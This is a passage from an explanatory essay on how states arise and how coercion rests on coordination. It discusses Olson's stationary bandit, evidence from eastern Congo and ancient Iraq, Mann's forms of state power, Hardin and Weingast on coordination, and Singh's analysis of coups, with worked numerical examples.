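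Tilly's account leaves more room for cooperation than his title suggests. He wrote that one can recognise the importance of force without believing that authority rests only on threats. He also thought that ordinary people changed the European state by resisting it. When they fought hard against taxes and conscription, rulers conceded legal rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. These concessions limited what later rulers could do and began to make them less like racketeers.

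He admitted that the essay offered "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". In *Blood and Debt* (2002), the sociologist Miguel Centeno tested the link between war and state-building in Latin America. He found that governments there often paid for their wars with foreign loans and customs duties, and ended up with debts rather than strong tax offices. War seems to have built states where rulers had to raise the money from their own subjects.

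### Why a thief might settle down

In Tilly's account, rulers provide services because war forces them to. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, argued that a selfish ruler would provide some services even without a war. He got the idea from a biography of Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, but also used his army to suppress bandits. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he took their money every year, whereas the bandits soon moved on.

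Olson argued that a "roving bandit" has no reason to leave his victims anything, since someone else will take whatever he leaves. People who expect to lose their harvest plant little, so there is soon little to steal. A "stationary bandit" who keeps other thieves out can take from the same people every year. He collects more in the long run if he takes only part of the harvest, because people then have a reason to plant. Since he collects more when they produce more, he will also stop others from killing them and may pay for a road that makes them richer.

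A simple example shows how much such a ruler takes. Suppose people produce less as the tax rate *t* rises, so that total output is 100(1 − *t*). The ruler collects *t* × 100(1 − *t*). He collects 16 at a rate of 20 percent, when output is 80, and the same amount at 80 percent, when output is only 20. His revenue is highest at 50 percent, when output is 50 and he collects 25.

His subjects keep the other 25. If the threat of roving bandits had discouraged work so much that total output was only 10, they would be better off under him even if the bandits had taken none of it. Olson therefore objected to writers who called such states predatory. He compared the ruler to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle, rather than to a wolf. The comparison is only partly flattering, because a rancher looks after cattle in order to sell or eat them.

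The ruler will also provide less than his subjects would like. At a tax rate of 50 percent, he gets half of any increase in output. A road that costs 10 and raises output by 15 would leave the country 5 richer, but it would bring him only 7.5 in taxes, so he does not build it. He stops spending when another unit would raise output by less than 2. Olson called a ruler's share in his country's output an "encompassing interest". The larger the share, the more the ruler gains when output rises and loses when it falls.

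### Rulers who also earn a living

A dictator who lives only on taxes does not care that a higher rate discourages work, unless it reduces his revenue. A majority in a democracy also earns wages and profits, which fall when people produce less. Olson argued that even a completely selfish majority would therefore choose a lower tax than a dictator, and he later formalized the argument with the economist Martin McGuire.

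In the same example, suppose a ruling group earns a share *F* of all market income and can divide the tax revenue among its members. Its total income is

100*t*(1 − *t*) + *F* × 100(1 − *t*)².

The first part is the tax revenue, and the second is the group's share of what people have left after tax. The second part contains (1 − *t*) twice because a tax reduces what people produce and then takes a portion of it. Raising *t* slightly changes the group's income at a rate of 100[(1 − 2*t*) − 2*F*(1 − *t*)]. The group does best where this equals zero, which gives

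*t* = (1 − 2*F*) / (2(1 − *F*)).

If *F* is zero, the rate is 50 percent, as before. If the group earns a quarter of market income, the rate falls to 33 percent. If it earns half, the rate is zero, and the group collects only what it needs to pay for roads, courts and the like.

The formula assumes that everyone pays the same tax rate. The blog essay *How to think about democracy and autocracy in 2023* asks why the majority would not take only from the minority. The last row of the table shows what happens if a group that earns a quarter of market income exempts itself and taxes everyone else.

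| Who sets the tax | Tax rate | Total output | Rulers' income | Share of their untaxed output that other people keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler with no market income | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25% |
| A group that earns a quarter | 33% | 67 | 33 | 44% |
| A group that earns half | 0% | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| A group that earns a quarter and exempts itself | 50% for everyone else | 62.5 | 43.75 | 25% |

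The group gains by exempting itself, and other people are exactly as badly off as under a dictator. Olson's argument for majority rule therefore depends on something that keeps the majority from singling out others, such as a constitution or the chance that it will lose the next election.

Olson did not think that every democracy behaves like an encompassing majority. He estimated that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity, so it would keep seeking favours for its members until the cost to the country reached a hundred times the members' gain. In his model, decision-makers do less damage when they suffer a larger share of it, so an election improves on a dictator only if it puts people with a larger stake in charge.

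### Rulers who expect to leave

A stationary bandit protects property only while he expects to be around to tax it. Suppose a farmer has an ox worth 10, and the ruler can collect 2 a year in tax on the work it does. A ruler with a one in ten chance of losing power each year can expect about ten payments, or 20, so he leaves the ox alone. If the chance is one in three, he can expect only three payments, or 6, so he gains more by seizing the ox.

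Olson argued that a ruler gains by confiscating anything worth more than the taxes it will yield during his rule. He may also refuse to repay his debts, or print money and leave the inflation to his successor. Olson thought this explained why subjects were often sincere when they wished their king a long life, and why many accepted hereditary succession even though the king's son was very unlikely to be the best person for the job. A king who cares about his heir's revenue has a reason not to confiscate his subjects' property, even when he is dying.

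Subjects may stop investing even under a ruler who means to be patient, because they know that he could fall ill or face a coup, and that he can overrule any judge who tries to hold him to his promises. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had continuously respected their subjects' property and contracts. He concluded that the economies of dictatorships rarely perform well for more than a generation.

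Security in power can also make a ruler worse. The political scientist James Robinson argued in *When Is a State Predatory?* (2001) that roads and schools make people richer but may also help them organise against their ruler. A dictator who expects to stay for decades has a lot to lose if they do, so he may prefer to keep the country poor and stay in control. Olson's ruler would build any road that paid for itself in taxes, while Robinson's would first consider whether the road could help his opponents.

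### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Most states are much older than the statistics that could show how they began. But in eastern Congo, the government controlled so little of the countryside during and after the wars of the 1990s that militias, rebels and army units could set themselves up as rulers of individual villages and mines. The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra used this to test Olson's theory in *On the Origins of the State* (2018, final version published in 2020). According to an earlier version, *On the Origins of States*, his teams reconstructed the history of armed groups year by year with village elders and households in 380 war-torn areas.

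His test compared coltan, an ore used in electronics that is too bulky for miners to hide, with gold, which they can hide easily. When world demand for coltan surged in 2000, partly because of new games consoles, a group that controlled a coltan mine could collect much more by taxing it. Armed groups settled at the coltan mines, set up illegal customs posts and provided protection. When the gold price rose, they settled in the villages where gold miners spent their money, rather than at the mines, and introduced taxes, administrations and mining permits.

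These findings fit Olson's theory well. The armed groups set up a kind of government wherever they could tax the mineral wealth. They were not responding simply to the amount of wealth, because both minerals became more valuable. Villagers' need for protection cannot easily explain the difference between the two minerals, since gold attracts thieves at least as much as coltan does.

Sánchez de la Sierra also found that households were better off when a stationary bandit from a militia or the Congolese army ruled their village. He thought that whether an armed group benefits its subjects depends on its goals. The evidence for a benefit is weaker than the evidence about where groups settled, because a militia chooses its villages and may choose those already doing well. Villages without a stationary bandit were often exposed to raids, so the comparison is between stationary bandits and something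 close to Olson's roving bandits. The villagers might have gained far more from a government that taxed them less and answered to them.

A second study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* by Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, tested what happens when a stationary bandit loses his future income. By 2009, rebels were taxing, administering and protecting many remote villages in the region. A military operation then made it impossible for them to keep collecting taxes in the villages it targeted. It did not disarm them, and they began violently plundering the people they had been taxing.

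This is close to what Olson predicted, and it suggests that the rebels' earlier restraint had depended on their expected income. Some may have wanted revenge on villagers they suspected of helping the army, but revenge explains killings better than thefts. An attempt to free people from a racketeer can therefore leave them worse off for a time if it takes away his racket but not his weapons.

### Grain and the tax collector

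The cases of coltan and gold suggest that rulers settle where wealth is hard to hide. In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) argue that thousands of years ago, rulers likewise settled where crops were hard to hide. They argue that a surplus of food is no use to a ruler who cannot take it. This challenges the conventional account, in which farming produced a surplus that allowed some people to stop farming and rule the others.

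Farmers have to harvest wheat, barley or rice within a few weeks and store it for the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to arrive and can carry the grain away. Cassava, a starchy root, can stay in the ground for months until a family wants to eat it, but it rots within days once it is dug up. A collector would have to dig it up himself, and most of it would spoil before he could feed it to his soldiers.

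To test this, Mayshar and colleagues used the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of more than 1,200 traditional societies that records how many levels of authority, from none to four, each had above the local community. They estimated from soil and climate how many more calories the land could yield under cereals than under roots and tubers. Comparing societies by whether they actually grew grain would have been misleading, because an existing ruler might force farmers to grow what he could tax. Societies were more hierarchical where cereals had a larger advantage. Higher overall productivity of the land did not have this effect, and societies that lived on roots or tubers were about as hierarchical as those that did not farm at all.

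They also studied what happened after 1492, when ships carried maize, potatoes and cassava from the Americas to the Old World. The new crops changed the advantage of cereals over roots and tubers by different amounts in different places, while the soil and climate stayed much the same. Political hierarchy tended to grow where the advantage of cereals grew. Many subjects of the Inca empire lived on potatoes, which may make it look like an exception, but Andean farmers freeze-dried their potatoes into *chuño*, which keeps for years, and the empire stored it alongside maize.

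The study supports the coercion view of how states began, since it finds rulers where there was something to seize rather than where people had more to share. It provides less evidence on whether the people they ruled benefited. Mayshar called productive root crops a "curse of plenty" in the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022). He thinks they prevented states from emerging and held back economic development, which left the descendants of people nobody could tax poorer.

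The political scientist James C. Scott had made a similar argument about grain in *Against the Grain* (2017), but he thought that early states depended heavily on forced labour and that their subjects were often less healthy than people outside them. Many subjects ran away when they could, and he suspected that some city walls were built partly to keep taxpayers in. These claims are compatible with Mayshar's, since a state may make people richer after a thousand years even if it makes most of its first subjects miserable.

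Grain may also have made people want a ruler. A family with a year's food in one storehouse has more reason to fear thieves than one whose cassava is still in the ground. The study shows that hierarchy followed crops that were easy to seize, but this may have happened both because farmers wanted to protect those crops and because an elite wanted to take them.

### How people lose control of a state they need

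Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, criticised theories that reduce the state to force as well as those that reduce it to society's common purposes. He distinguished two meanings of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with other groups. A Roman emperor, for example, could have almost anyone near him killed. Infrastructural power is the ability to carry out decisions throughout the territory, using, for example, roads, written records and tax offices. The emperor had much less of this power, because a farmer in a distant province might never meet one of his officials.

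A state can have either kind of power without the other, which gives four types.

| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Weak despotic power | Feudal, such as medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic, such as modern capitalist democracies |
| Strong despotic power | Imperial, such as Rome and ancient Egypt | Authoritarian, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

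Modern democracies can deduct tax from nearly everyone's wages, which no government could do before about 1850, but their leaders cannot openly kill their opponents. Mann thought Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably given up some infrastructural power to keep their despotic power. As Arendt would have expected, neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain, where the government had less despotic power but more people took part.

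Despotic power is a form of distributive power. Infrastructural power looks more like collective power, but whoever controls the state can use it. Mann acknowledged that infrastructural power makes individuals and weak minorities easier to oppress. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) adds that it can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime. In 1942, for example, the US army used neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans to help plan their removal from the West Coast. The counts came from the Census Bureau, which had collected the information to run a democracy.

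Mann summarised the growth of despotism as "First function, then exploitation". People hand resources to a centre because some tasks, such as storing food from different regions or commanding an army, are easier to organise from one place. Once the centre has those resources, its officials can use them against any single group, even if society as a whole is much richer than they are. The groups that set up the centre can't easily do its work themselves and can't agree on how to control it.

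But people usually notice when a leader tries to make temporary authority permanent. Mann pointed out that small societies take precautions against it, and that permanent states arose independently in only a few places, most of them river valleys. In *The first empires of domination*, a chapter of his 1986 book *The Sources of Social Power*, he describes the farmers in those valleys as living in a "social cage". Irrigated land fed far more people than the surrounding country, so their collective power grew enormously, but the land also tied them to one place. Unlike a hunter, who could walk away from a chief he disliked, a farmer who left would lose the fields and ditches his family had worked on for years.

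Later rulers added what Mann, following the nineteenth-century sociologist Herbert Spencer, called compulsory cooperation. Before machines, the usual way to increase output was to make people work harder, and an army could do that in mines, on plantations and on irrigated land. The army used the extra output to conquer more territory and keep trade routes safe, which increased output again. Mann wrote that this could benefit society at large, "or at least" its dominant groups. He needed the qualification because a slave in a silver mine, for example, added to Rome's collective power but got nothing from it.

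Mann estimated that ancient Near Eastern armies could march only 60 to 75 miles without fresh supplies, so an emperor had to leave most government to local landowners, who gradually turned his land grants and tax rights into their own property. Rulers also lost exclusive use of their techniques. Scribes in Mesopotamian temples and palaces had developed writing to keep accounts, but by about 1000 BC, traders and small city-states were using simpler alphabets to compete with the great empires. Mann thought this cycle had repeatedly weakened despotic states, and he did not know whether industrial states such as the Soviet Union had found a way to end it.

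### When the rivers moved

*The Economic Origins of Government* (2023), by Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring, is economists' most direct attempt to find out whether early governments arose to organise people or to rob them. It studies southern Iraq, the site of Mann's first cage, and uses the fact that the Tigris and Euphrates sometimes changed course. Households beside a river could each dig short ditches to water their fields. If the river moved away, they needed a long canal, which no household could dig alone.

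If governments arose to extract wealth, they should have become less common where the river had moved away, because dry land produces little worth taking. If they arose to coordinate people, they should have become more common there, because the farmers now needed a canal.

Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring divided the region into five-kilometre squares and used archaeological surveys to record where settlements, canals and city-states appeared. They compared squares that lost their river, especially after a shift in the early third millennium BC, with squares that kept their water. The squares that lost their river were more likely to come under a city-state's rule and to get canals, and their inhabitants paid tribute. In this setting, the coordination view predicted the outcome better. A government appeared when farmers, like the households that needed a levee, faced a task that none of them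 could do alone.

Archaeologists can identify a canal more easily than they can tell whether people wanted it. Someone who controls a long canal can threaten to cut off a farmer's water, which is harder to do when the farmer lives beside the river. A ruler who planned ahead might have built the canal for that reason. The prospect of future tribute would also have attracted Olson's stationary bandit, who considers what land will produce once he has improved it. The finding is therefore strong evidence against the view that rulers were thieves who looked only for existing wealth, but weaker evidence against the view that they were thieves who invested.

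Southern Iraq also had cities and powerful temples before this shift, so some of the new governments may have copied or spread from older ones. Jeanet Bentzen, Nicolai Kaarsen and Asger Wingender found in *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2017) that countries whose land is well suited to irrigation still tend to be less democratic. They think elites there could monopolise water and the land that depended on it. If so, farmers who got a government because they needed a canal may have left their descendants with a government that the descendants could not control.

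### Which came first

The evidence from Iraq fits Mann's order of events, in which people first need a centre and then lose control of it, while the evidence from Congo fits Olson's, in which an armed group first seizes a place and then finds it profitable to provide services. States need not all have begun in the same way. Farmers in ancient Iraq had both a shared task and a crop, barley, that a ruler could carry off. A government might have been unable to feed its officials without such a crop, and would have faced more resistance without the shared task.

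Domhoff (2012), in *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, proposes a longer sequence in which hunting and gathering bands had collective power based on cooperation, and distributive power came much later. This is plausible for human history as a whole, but it doesn't show how any particular state began, since people who already cooperate in a village may still first encounter a state when its soldiers arrive.

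Both routes lead to rulers who coerce and provide at the same time, so we can infer little from the order of events about how much their subjects get. That seems to depend more on whether subjects can refuse, hide or leave. Congolese gold miners could hide their output from collectors at the mine, but farmers in an irrigated valley could hide little of theirs. Tilly's Europeans could make war so expensive for a king that he gave them a parliament. Tilly worried about the new states of his own time, many of which got their weapons from the United States or the Soviet Union. Their generals did not need to bargain with taxpayers for an army, and had made few of the concessions European kings had.

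Olson thought democracy emerged only where nobody was strong enough to become the next dictator. After the civil wars of seventeenth-century England, no group could defeat all the others, and the groups' members lived too close together to divide the country into small tyrannies. In 1689, they settled for a parliament that included them all, with judges to protect each from the rest, which they could accept even if each would rather have ruled alone.

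Olson treated the stationary bandit as a single person and the bandit's army as his property. But the people in Feng Yuxiang's army had interests of their own, and in 1929 two of his best generals, Han Fuju and Shi Yousan, took their troops over to his rival Chiang Kai-shek.

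## How coordination makes coercion possible

Feng could not have stopped his two generals by himself. He would have had to order other officers to arrest them, and each of those officers would have wondered whether the others would obey. The American political scientist Russell Hardin built a theory of power on this point in *One for All* (1995), a book mainly about nationalism and ethnic conflict. He argued that a ruler's ability to threaten people comes from coordination among those who carry out the threats.

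A soldier who refuses an order alone can expect the others to arrest him, but if the whole regiment refuses, nobody is left to make the arrests. So soldiers who hate the ruler may each obey because they expect the others to obey. Their obedience is then an equilibrium, like driving on the right, even if every soldier would prefer a different ruler. Arendt had observed that slaveholders stayed in control by standing together, and Hardin's theory explains why enforcers might do so without believing in what they enforce.

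Hardin called this a dual coordination theory, because it also depends on the ruler's subjects failing to coordinate. A government can rule without directly threatening everyone, as long as it makes each person better off complying while the others comply. This holds even if all of them would do better by resisting together.

Coordination may also explain how a ruler first gains power. Hardin's *Economic Theories of the State* (1997) points out a problem with the idea that people create states to supply shared benefits such as defence. If the ten households can't get one another to pay for a levee, they will have the same trouble getting one another to pay for a collector, since a collector benefits everyone too. Hardin preferred an explanation he found in Adam Smith, in which herders in dangerous country join the strongest band because it protects them best. None of them sacrifices anything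 for the others, but each recruit makes the leader stronger, until he can coerce any one of them.

Hardin claimed David Hume as a forerunner. The philosopher Brian Barry disputed this in *David Hume as a Social Theorist* (2010), arguing that Hume was mainly concerned with the free-rider problem that the households face. Barry took Hume to think that large societies need states because only a state can solve that problem among so many people. But the two accounts may apply to different people. The households will not pay without a threat, which fits Barry's reading. The guards who make the threat are in the situation Hardin described, since each does best by doing what the other guards do.

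### One police force, two outcomes

Citizens who face a threat may also need to guess what other citizens will do. Luhmann's tax office could seize only 50 vans, so refusing to pay became worthwhile if enough people refused. An invented example with 1,000 citizens shows how much depends on what they expect each other to do.

Each citizen gains 10 by disobeying. The police can punish 50 of those who disobey, chosen at random, and the penalty is 100 each. If *D* people disobey, and *D* is more than 50, each has a 50/*D* chance of punishment, so the average penalty is 5,000/*D*.

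| Number who disobey | Chance of punishment | Average penalty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100 | Obey |
| 200 | 25% | 25 | Obey |
| 500 | 10% | 10 | Either |
| 800 | 6.25% | 6.25 | Disobey |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5 | Disobey |

Citizens do better by obeying if they expect fewer than 500 people to disobey, and by disobeying if they expect more than 500. If everyone expects obedience, everyone obeys and the police punish nobody. If everyone expects disobedience, all 1,000 disobey, the police punish 50 of them, and each citizen is 5 better off on average. The police, the penalty and the citizens' wishes are the same in both cases. An observer can therefore learn little from widespread obedience about how close a government is to collapse.

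More generally, if the police can punish *P* people, the turning point is 10*P*. Suppose two fifths of the police stop coming to work, so that *P* falls from 50 to 30 and the turning point from 500 to 300. If citizens expect 100 people to disobey, they will keep obeying. If a rumour leads them to expect 400, everyone now has a reason to disobey. Sharp wrote in *Social Power and Political Freedom* that a ruler's power weakens roughly in proportion to the cooperation he loses. In this example, the ruler's capacity to punish declines in proportion, but obedience either holds or collapses.

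If the police can punish more than 100 people, each person is better off obeying even when everyone else disobeys, so collapse is no longer an equilibrium. The police could gain this capacity by hiring more officers or by using machines that let each officer punish more people.

A ruler might also manage it with the original 50 punishments by changing how the police choose whom to punish. Suppose they publish a list of all 1,000 citizens and promise to punish the first 50 people on it who disobey. The first 50 citizens will obey, because they are certain to be punished if they don't. The next 50 can work this out and see that they would now be first in line, so they obey too. The same reasoning applies all the way down the list.

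Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer simulated a version of this idea in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). They found that police who concentrate their punishments, especially after giving warnings, can move a population from widespread offending to widespread compliance while punishing fewer people than they would at random. They were writing about ordinary crime, but a dictator's police could use the same method. Its weakness, which matters more in politics than in ordinary crime, is that if the 50 people at the top of the list are willing to go to prison, they use up all the punishments and everyone below them can disobey safely.

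### A ruler and two groups of citizens

People write constitutions partly to stop rulers from exploiting this kind of advantage, but a constitution can't enforce itself. Hardin (2014), in *Social Yes; Contract No*, objected to calling a constitution a contract because no outside body enforces it the way a court enforces a contract. He thought constitutions last because people build their plans around them. Anyone who ignores the established rules is then worse off, often without anybody having to punish him, and a group that wants different rules has to persuade everyone else to change at the same time.

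In Cristina Buarque and Fernando Lattman-Weltman's *Interview with Russell Hardin* (2013), Hardin called acquiescence "the main story" of democratic life. His example was the 40 percent of Americans who do not vote in an election year and live with whatever the others decide. He admitted that acquiescence is hard to measure. It can also have different causes, since people may stay at home because they find politics dull or because they are afraid to complain.

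Acquiescence explains why citizens put up with a constitution, but not why a ruler would when he might gain by breaking it. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) argued that officials respect limits on their power when it is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens can coordinate to punish them. In his game, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and loses power only if both resist him.

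The payoffs in this example are invented to illustrate the game. Farmers and merchants each have property worth 8, and the ruler collects a lawful income of 2. He may seize 6 from one group or both. A group that resists loses 1. If both resist, they recover the seized property and the ruler loses everything.

| What the ruler does | What the groups do | Farmers | Merchants | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
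| Respects the limits | Nothing | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Seizes 6 from each group | Both give in | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Seizes 6 from each group | Only the farmers resist | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Seizes 6 from each group | Both resist | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Seizes 6 from the farmers | Both give in | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Seizes 6 from the farmers | Both resist | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Seizes 6 from the farmers and gives 2 to the merchants | Both give in | 2 | 10 | 6 |

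If the ruler robs both groups, each wants to resist as long as the other does, so they only need to agree on when to act. A ruler who robs only the farmers is much safer, because the merchants get 8 by standing aside and 7 by helping the farmers resist. The farmers can't win alone, so they give in. The ruler is safer still if he shares what he takes with the merchants. He ends up with 6 instead of 8, but the merchants would now lose 3 instead of 1 by joining the farmers.

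The merchants may still help if they think about later years. Standing aside saves them 1 today, but if the ruler robs them next year and the farmers refuse to help in return, they lose 6. A ruler who wants to stop the groups from helping each other therefore has to persuade the merchants that he will keep paying them and never turn on them. Weingast found that when the game repeats, citizens may end up defending each other or letting the ruler prey on one group indefinitely. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the citizens' interests alone do not determine which one a country gets.

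Weingast's best-known example is seventeenth-century England. In the early 1680s, Charles II used new town charters to drive his Whig opponents out of local office, and the Tories went along with it. His brother James II then turned on the Tories too. In 1688, leading members of both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and James fled. Parliament's Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed what James had done wrong, so that both parties would recognise the same acts if a later king tried them.

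Such a list matters because resistance fails if only one group thinks the ruler has broken the rules. If farmers see a wartime seizure of grain as theft and merchants see it as a normal tax, the farmers will resist alone. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), Hadfield and Weingast extended the argument to law in general. They criticised social scientists who equate law with a stable government that can enforce its rules. They argued that ordinary people can do much of the punishing, but only if they share a way of deciding what deserves punishment.

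The citizens of ancient Athens managed this after a civil war. A group of oligarchs known as the Thirty Tyrants took over the city in 404 BC and killed about 1,500 people. When the democrats regained control the next year, the Athenians swore an amnesty that protected most of the oligarchs' supporters. They had earlier used the courts to get rid of suspected oligarchs, but this time they kept to the amnesty, and *The logic of coordination* (2016) attributes this to citizens' ability to coordinate in defence of the law. Their methods were not always lawful. According to the Aristotelian *Constitution of the Athenians*, when one man began to stir up old grievances, the politician Archinus persuaded the council to execute him without trial, and nobody broke the amnesty after that.

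Historical cases like these can't show what would have happened if the citizens had been unable to communicate. The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui tested the effect of communication in a 2007 laboratory experiment, in which players earned money in a game much like Weingast's. When the two citizens could not communicate, the leader left both of them alone in only 7 percent of cases. When they could exchange non-binding messages about their plans, the figure rose to between 25 and 37 percent, so leaders still took something in most cases. Leaders who could read the messages used them to choose whom to take money from.

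### How officers choose sides in a coup

Coups test Hardin's claim about enforcers more directly, because they force soldiers to choose between two sets of commanders. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that a coup is mainly a coordination game, in which most officers back the side they expect everyone else to back. He compared this explanation with two others, in which a coup resembles a battle that the stronger side wins or an election in which officers back the side they prefer. Officers want to avoid a civil war within the army, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* calls choosing the wrong side "supremely dangerous".

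Singh assembled data on 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. He also studied ten attempts in Ghana, and Mitchell Sutton notes in a review that Singh interviewed many people who had taken part or stood by. About two thirds of the attempts by the most senior officers succeeded, compared with about two fifths of those by officers in the middle, such as majors and colonels, and less than a third of those by junior officers and enlisted men.

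Singh attributed the pattern to each group's ability to shape expectations. Generals can call a meeting and give orders through the normal chain of command, so their subordinates assume that others will obey. Colonels command only their own units, so they have to convince the rest of the army that they have already won, which they usually try to do by broadcasting. Sergeants have the hardest task, because few people expect an army to obey them.

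In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said that when plotters claim to be in control, they usually aren't yet, and that they make the claim to "create self-fulfilling expectations". A broadcast does this better than a series of phone calls because each officer who hears it knows that every other commander has heard it too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh drew this idea from Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows that everyone else knows. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares the technique to surrounding a hesitant politician with one's supporters until he thinks the vote is already decided.

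On 4 June 1979, mutinous soldiers in Ghana freed a junior air force officer, Jerry Rawlings, from custody and took him to the state radio station, where he announced a revolt. The army commander, Major General Neville Odartey-Wellington, retook the station and broadcast his own appeal. He died in the fighting later that day, and the mutineers took power.

The Soviet coup of August 1991, to which Singh devotes a chapter, shows that rank and weapons are not enough to seize power. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they had tanks in Moscow. But their nominal leader's hands shook at a televised press conference, and the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, standing on a tank and defying them. Officers who watched had little reason to think the plotters would win, and the coup collapsed within three days.

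Broadcasting has since become harder to control. Edward Luttwak wrote in the preface to the 2016 edition of *Coup d’État* that plotters can no longer gain much by seizing "the radio station", because even very small countries may have a dozen. That July, plotters in Turkey seized the state broadcaster but did not shut down CNN Türk in time to stop President Erdoğan from appearing on it by video call. The change makes Singh's advice to plotters less useful than it was in 1979, but it doesn't undermine his theory, since Erdoğan also used a broadcast to tell officers that the other side had not won.

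*Coups and regimes*, a set of course notes based on Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's data, counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that this success rate reflects plotters more than the governments they attack, because plotters choose when to move. If they value winning exactly as much as they fear being executed if they fail, they will act once they think their chance of success has reached one half. If the ruler makes coups harder, plotters wait longer and try less often, but their attempts succeed about as often as before.

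The same reasoning suggests another explanation for Singh's findings about rank. A general has more to lose than a sergeant and may wait for better odds, so his attempts could succeed more often even if rank did not help him coordinate. Singh's accounts of what officers did during particular coups are better evidence for his theory than the success rates.

Capozza also treats coups as coordination among elites, but adds that the winners often purge officers who backed the losers. A worker may let others take the risk of an ordinary strike, but an officer who waits may be treated as an enemy by the winner, so he has a reason to join early. In Capozza's model, a reputation for savagery therefore helps plotters, up to the point where other officers fear them too much to want them in power. The model also implies that terror protects a ruler if he shoots only plotters, but endangers him if he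 shoots officers at random, because loyalty then no longer keeps them safe.

Rulers can also make it harder for plotters to win everyone over. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) found that coups were more likely to fail where rulers kept armed forces outside the army's command, such as a presidential guard. This fits Singh's theory, since a general cannot give orders to such a force. It also fits the view that coups resemble battles, because the plotters have more people to fight.

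### Conventions that favour one side

Power that rests on coordination is not necessarily good for the people subject to it. Drivers all gain when everyone drives on the right, but people can also coordinate in ways that give nearly all the benefit to one side.

Suppose two regions need a common official language. The region whose language is chosen would get a benefit of 9 and the other would get 3, while without a common language each gets 1. Once officials have adopted the first region's language, the second would lose 2 by going back to its own, so it keeps to the arrangement, perhaps for centuries. Defenders of the arrangement are right that both regions gain from a common language, and critics are right that the first region gets 9 because the second learned its language.

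The American Constitution shows that some people may gain nothing from coordination. Hardin thought it succeeded because it coordinated the groups that could have wrecked it, such as merchants and planters, who wanted a national market. In 1790, nearly a fifth of the population were slaves. The Constitution required free states to return those who escaped, so cooperation between white Americans in different states made it easier for planters to coerce the people they owned.

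In *Power and Political Institutions*, the political scientist Terry Moe criticized theories that explain political institutions by their shared benefits, arguing that institutions often help some people and harm others. The losers may go along because the winners control the government and would leave them even worse off if they refused. The ten households, for example, would pay even the levy that left them worse off than they would be with no ruler, because each does better by paying than by refusing alone.

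A rule can also apply to everyone without treating everyone the same. In *Coordination and Coercion*, Wallis and North distinguish impersonal rules, which treat everyone alike, from anonymous rules, which let strangers deal with each other because each knows what organisation the other belongs to. For example, a court might hear a stranger's claim because he belongs to the merchants' guild, but refuse to hear a labourer's. They think most societies can support anonymous rules but not impersonal ones.

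Foot-binding in China shows that a harmful convention can persist without anyone enforcing it, and even against a ruler's orders. Families broke and bound their young daughters' feet because they feared nobody would marry a girl with natural feet. A family that stopped alone would have harmed its daughter's prospects without changing the custom. The Qing emperors tried to ban the practice in the seventeenth century and failed.

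In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie explained why footbinding disappeared within a generation. Reformers founded societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Members' daughters could then marry other members' sons. In one rural district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and to zero by 1919.

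Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates found in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) that foot-binding kept girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, and that it declined when factory cloth made their work less valuable. If they are right, many families lost an economic reason to bind their daughters' feet, but any family that stopped would still have to find a husband for a daughter with natural feet.

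## Philosophers on whether authority must rest on threats

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, although no official punished those who stopped. Philosophers have asked whether people could follow a government's rules in a similar way, without any threat of punishment. The American philosopher John Rawls thought not, writing in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that political power is "always coercive power", backed by the government's use of sanctions.

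Rawls repeated the claim in *Justice as Fairness* (2001), but added that in a constitutional democracy political power is also the power of equal citizens as a collective body. He saw no conflict between the two descriptions. Citizens together make the law, and the state imposes it on each of them, including those who reject the reasons for it.

Rawls used the claim to explain why political power needs a special justification. People are born into a state and, he assumed, leave it only when they die. The right to emigrate does not make a state's authority voluntary in the way that freedom to leave a church makes the church's voluntary. He concluded that citizens use political power properly only under a constitution whose essentials they could all, as free and equal people, reasonably be expected to endorse.

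If most citizens believed that nobody outside their church could be saved and wanted a law making everyone join, Rawls would object even if the belief were true. He argues that every citizen has an equal share in political power, so it is unreasonable for some to use it to force a religious doctrine on others who have reasonable grounds to doubt it.

Rawls, however, did not want a just society to depend on fear. He hoped that people who grew up under just institutions would come to support them willingly. If everyone did, it is not obvious why the society would still need penalties.

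### A society of angels

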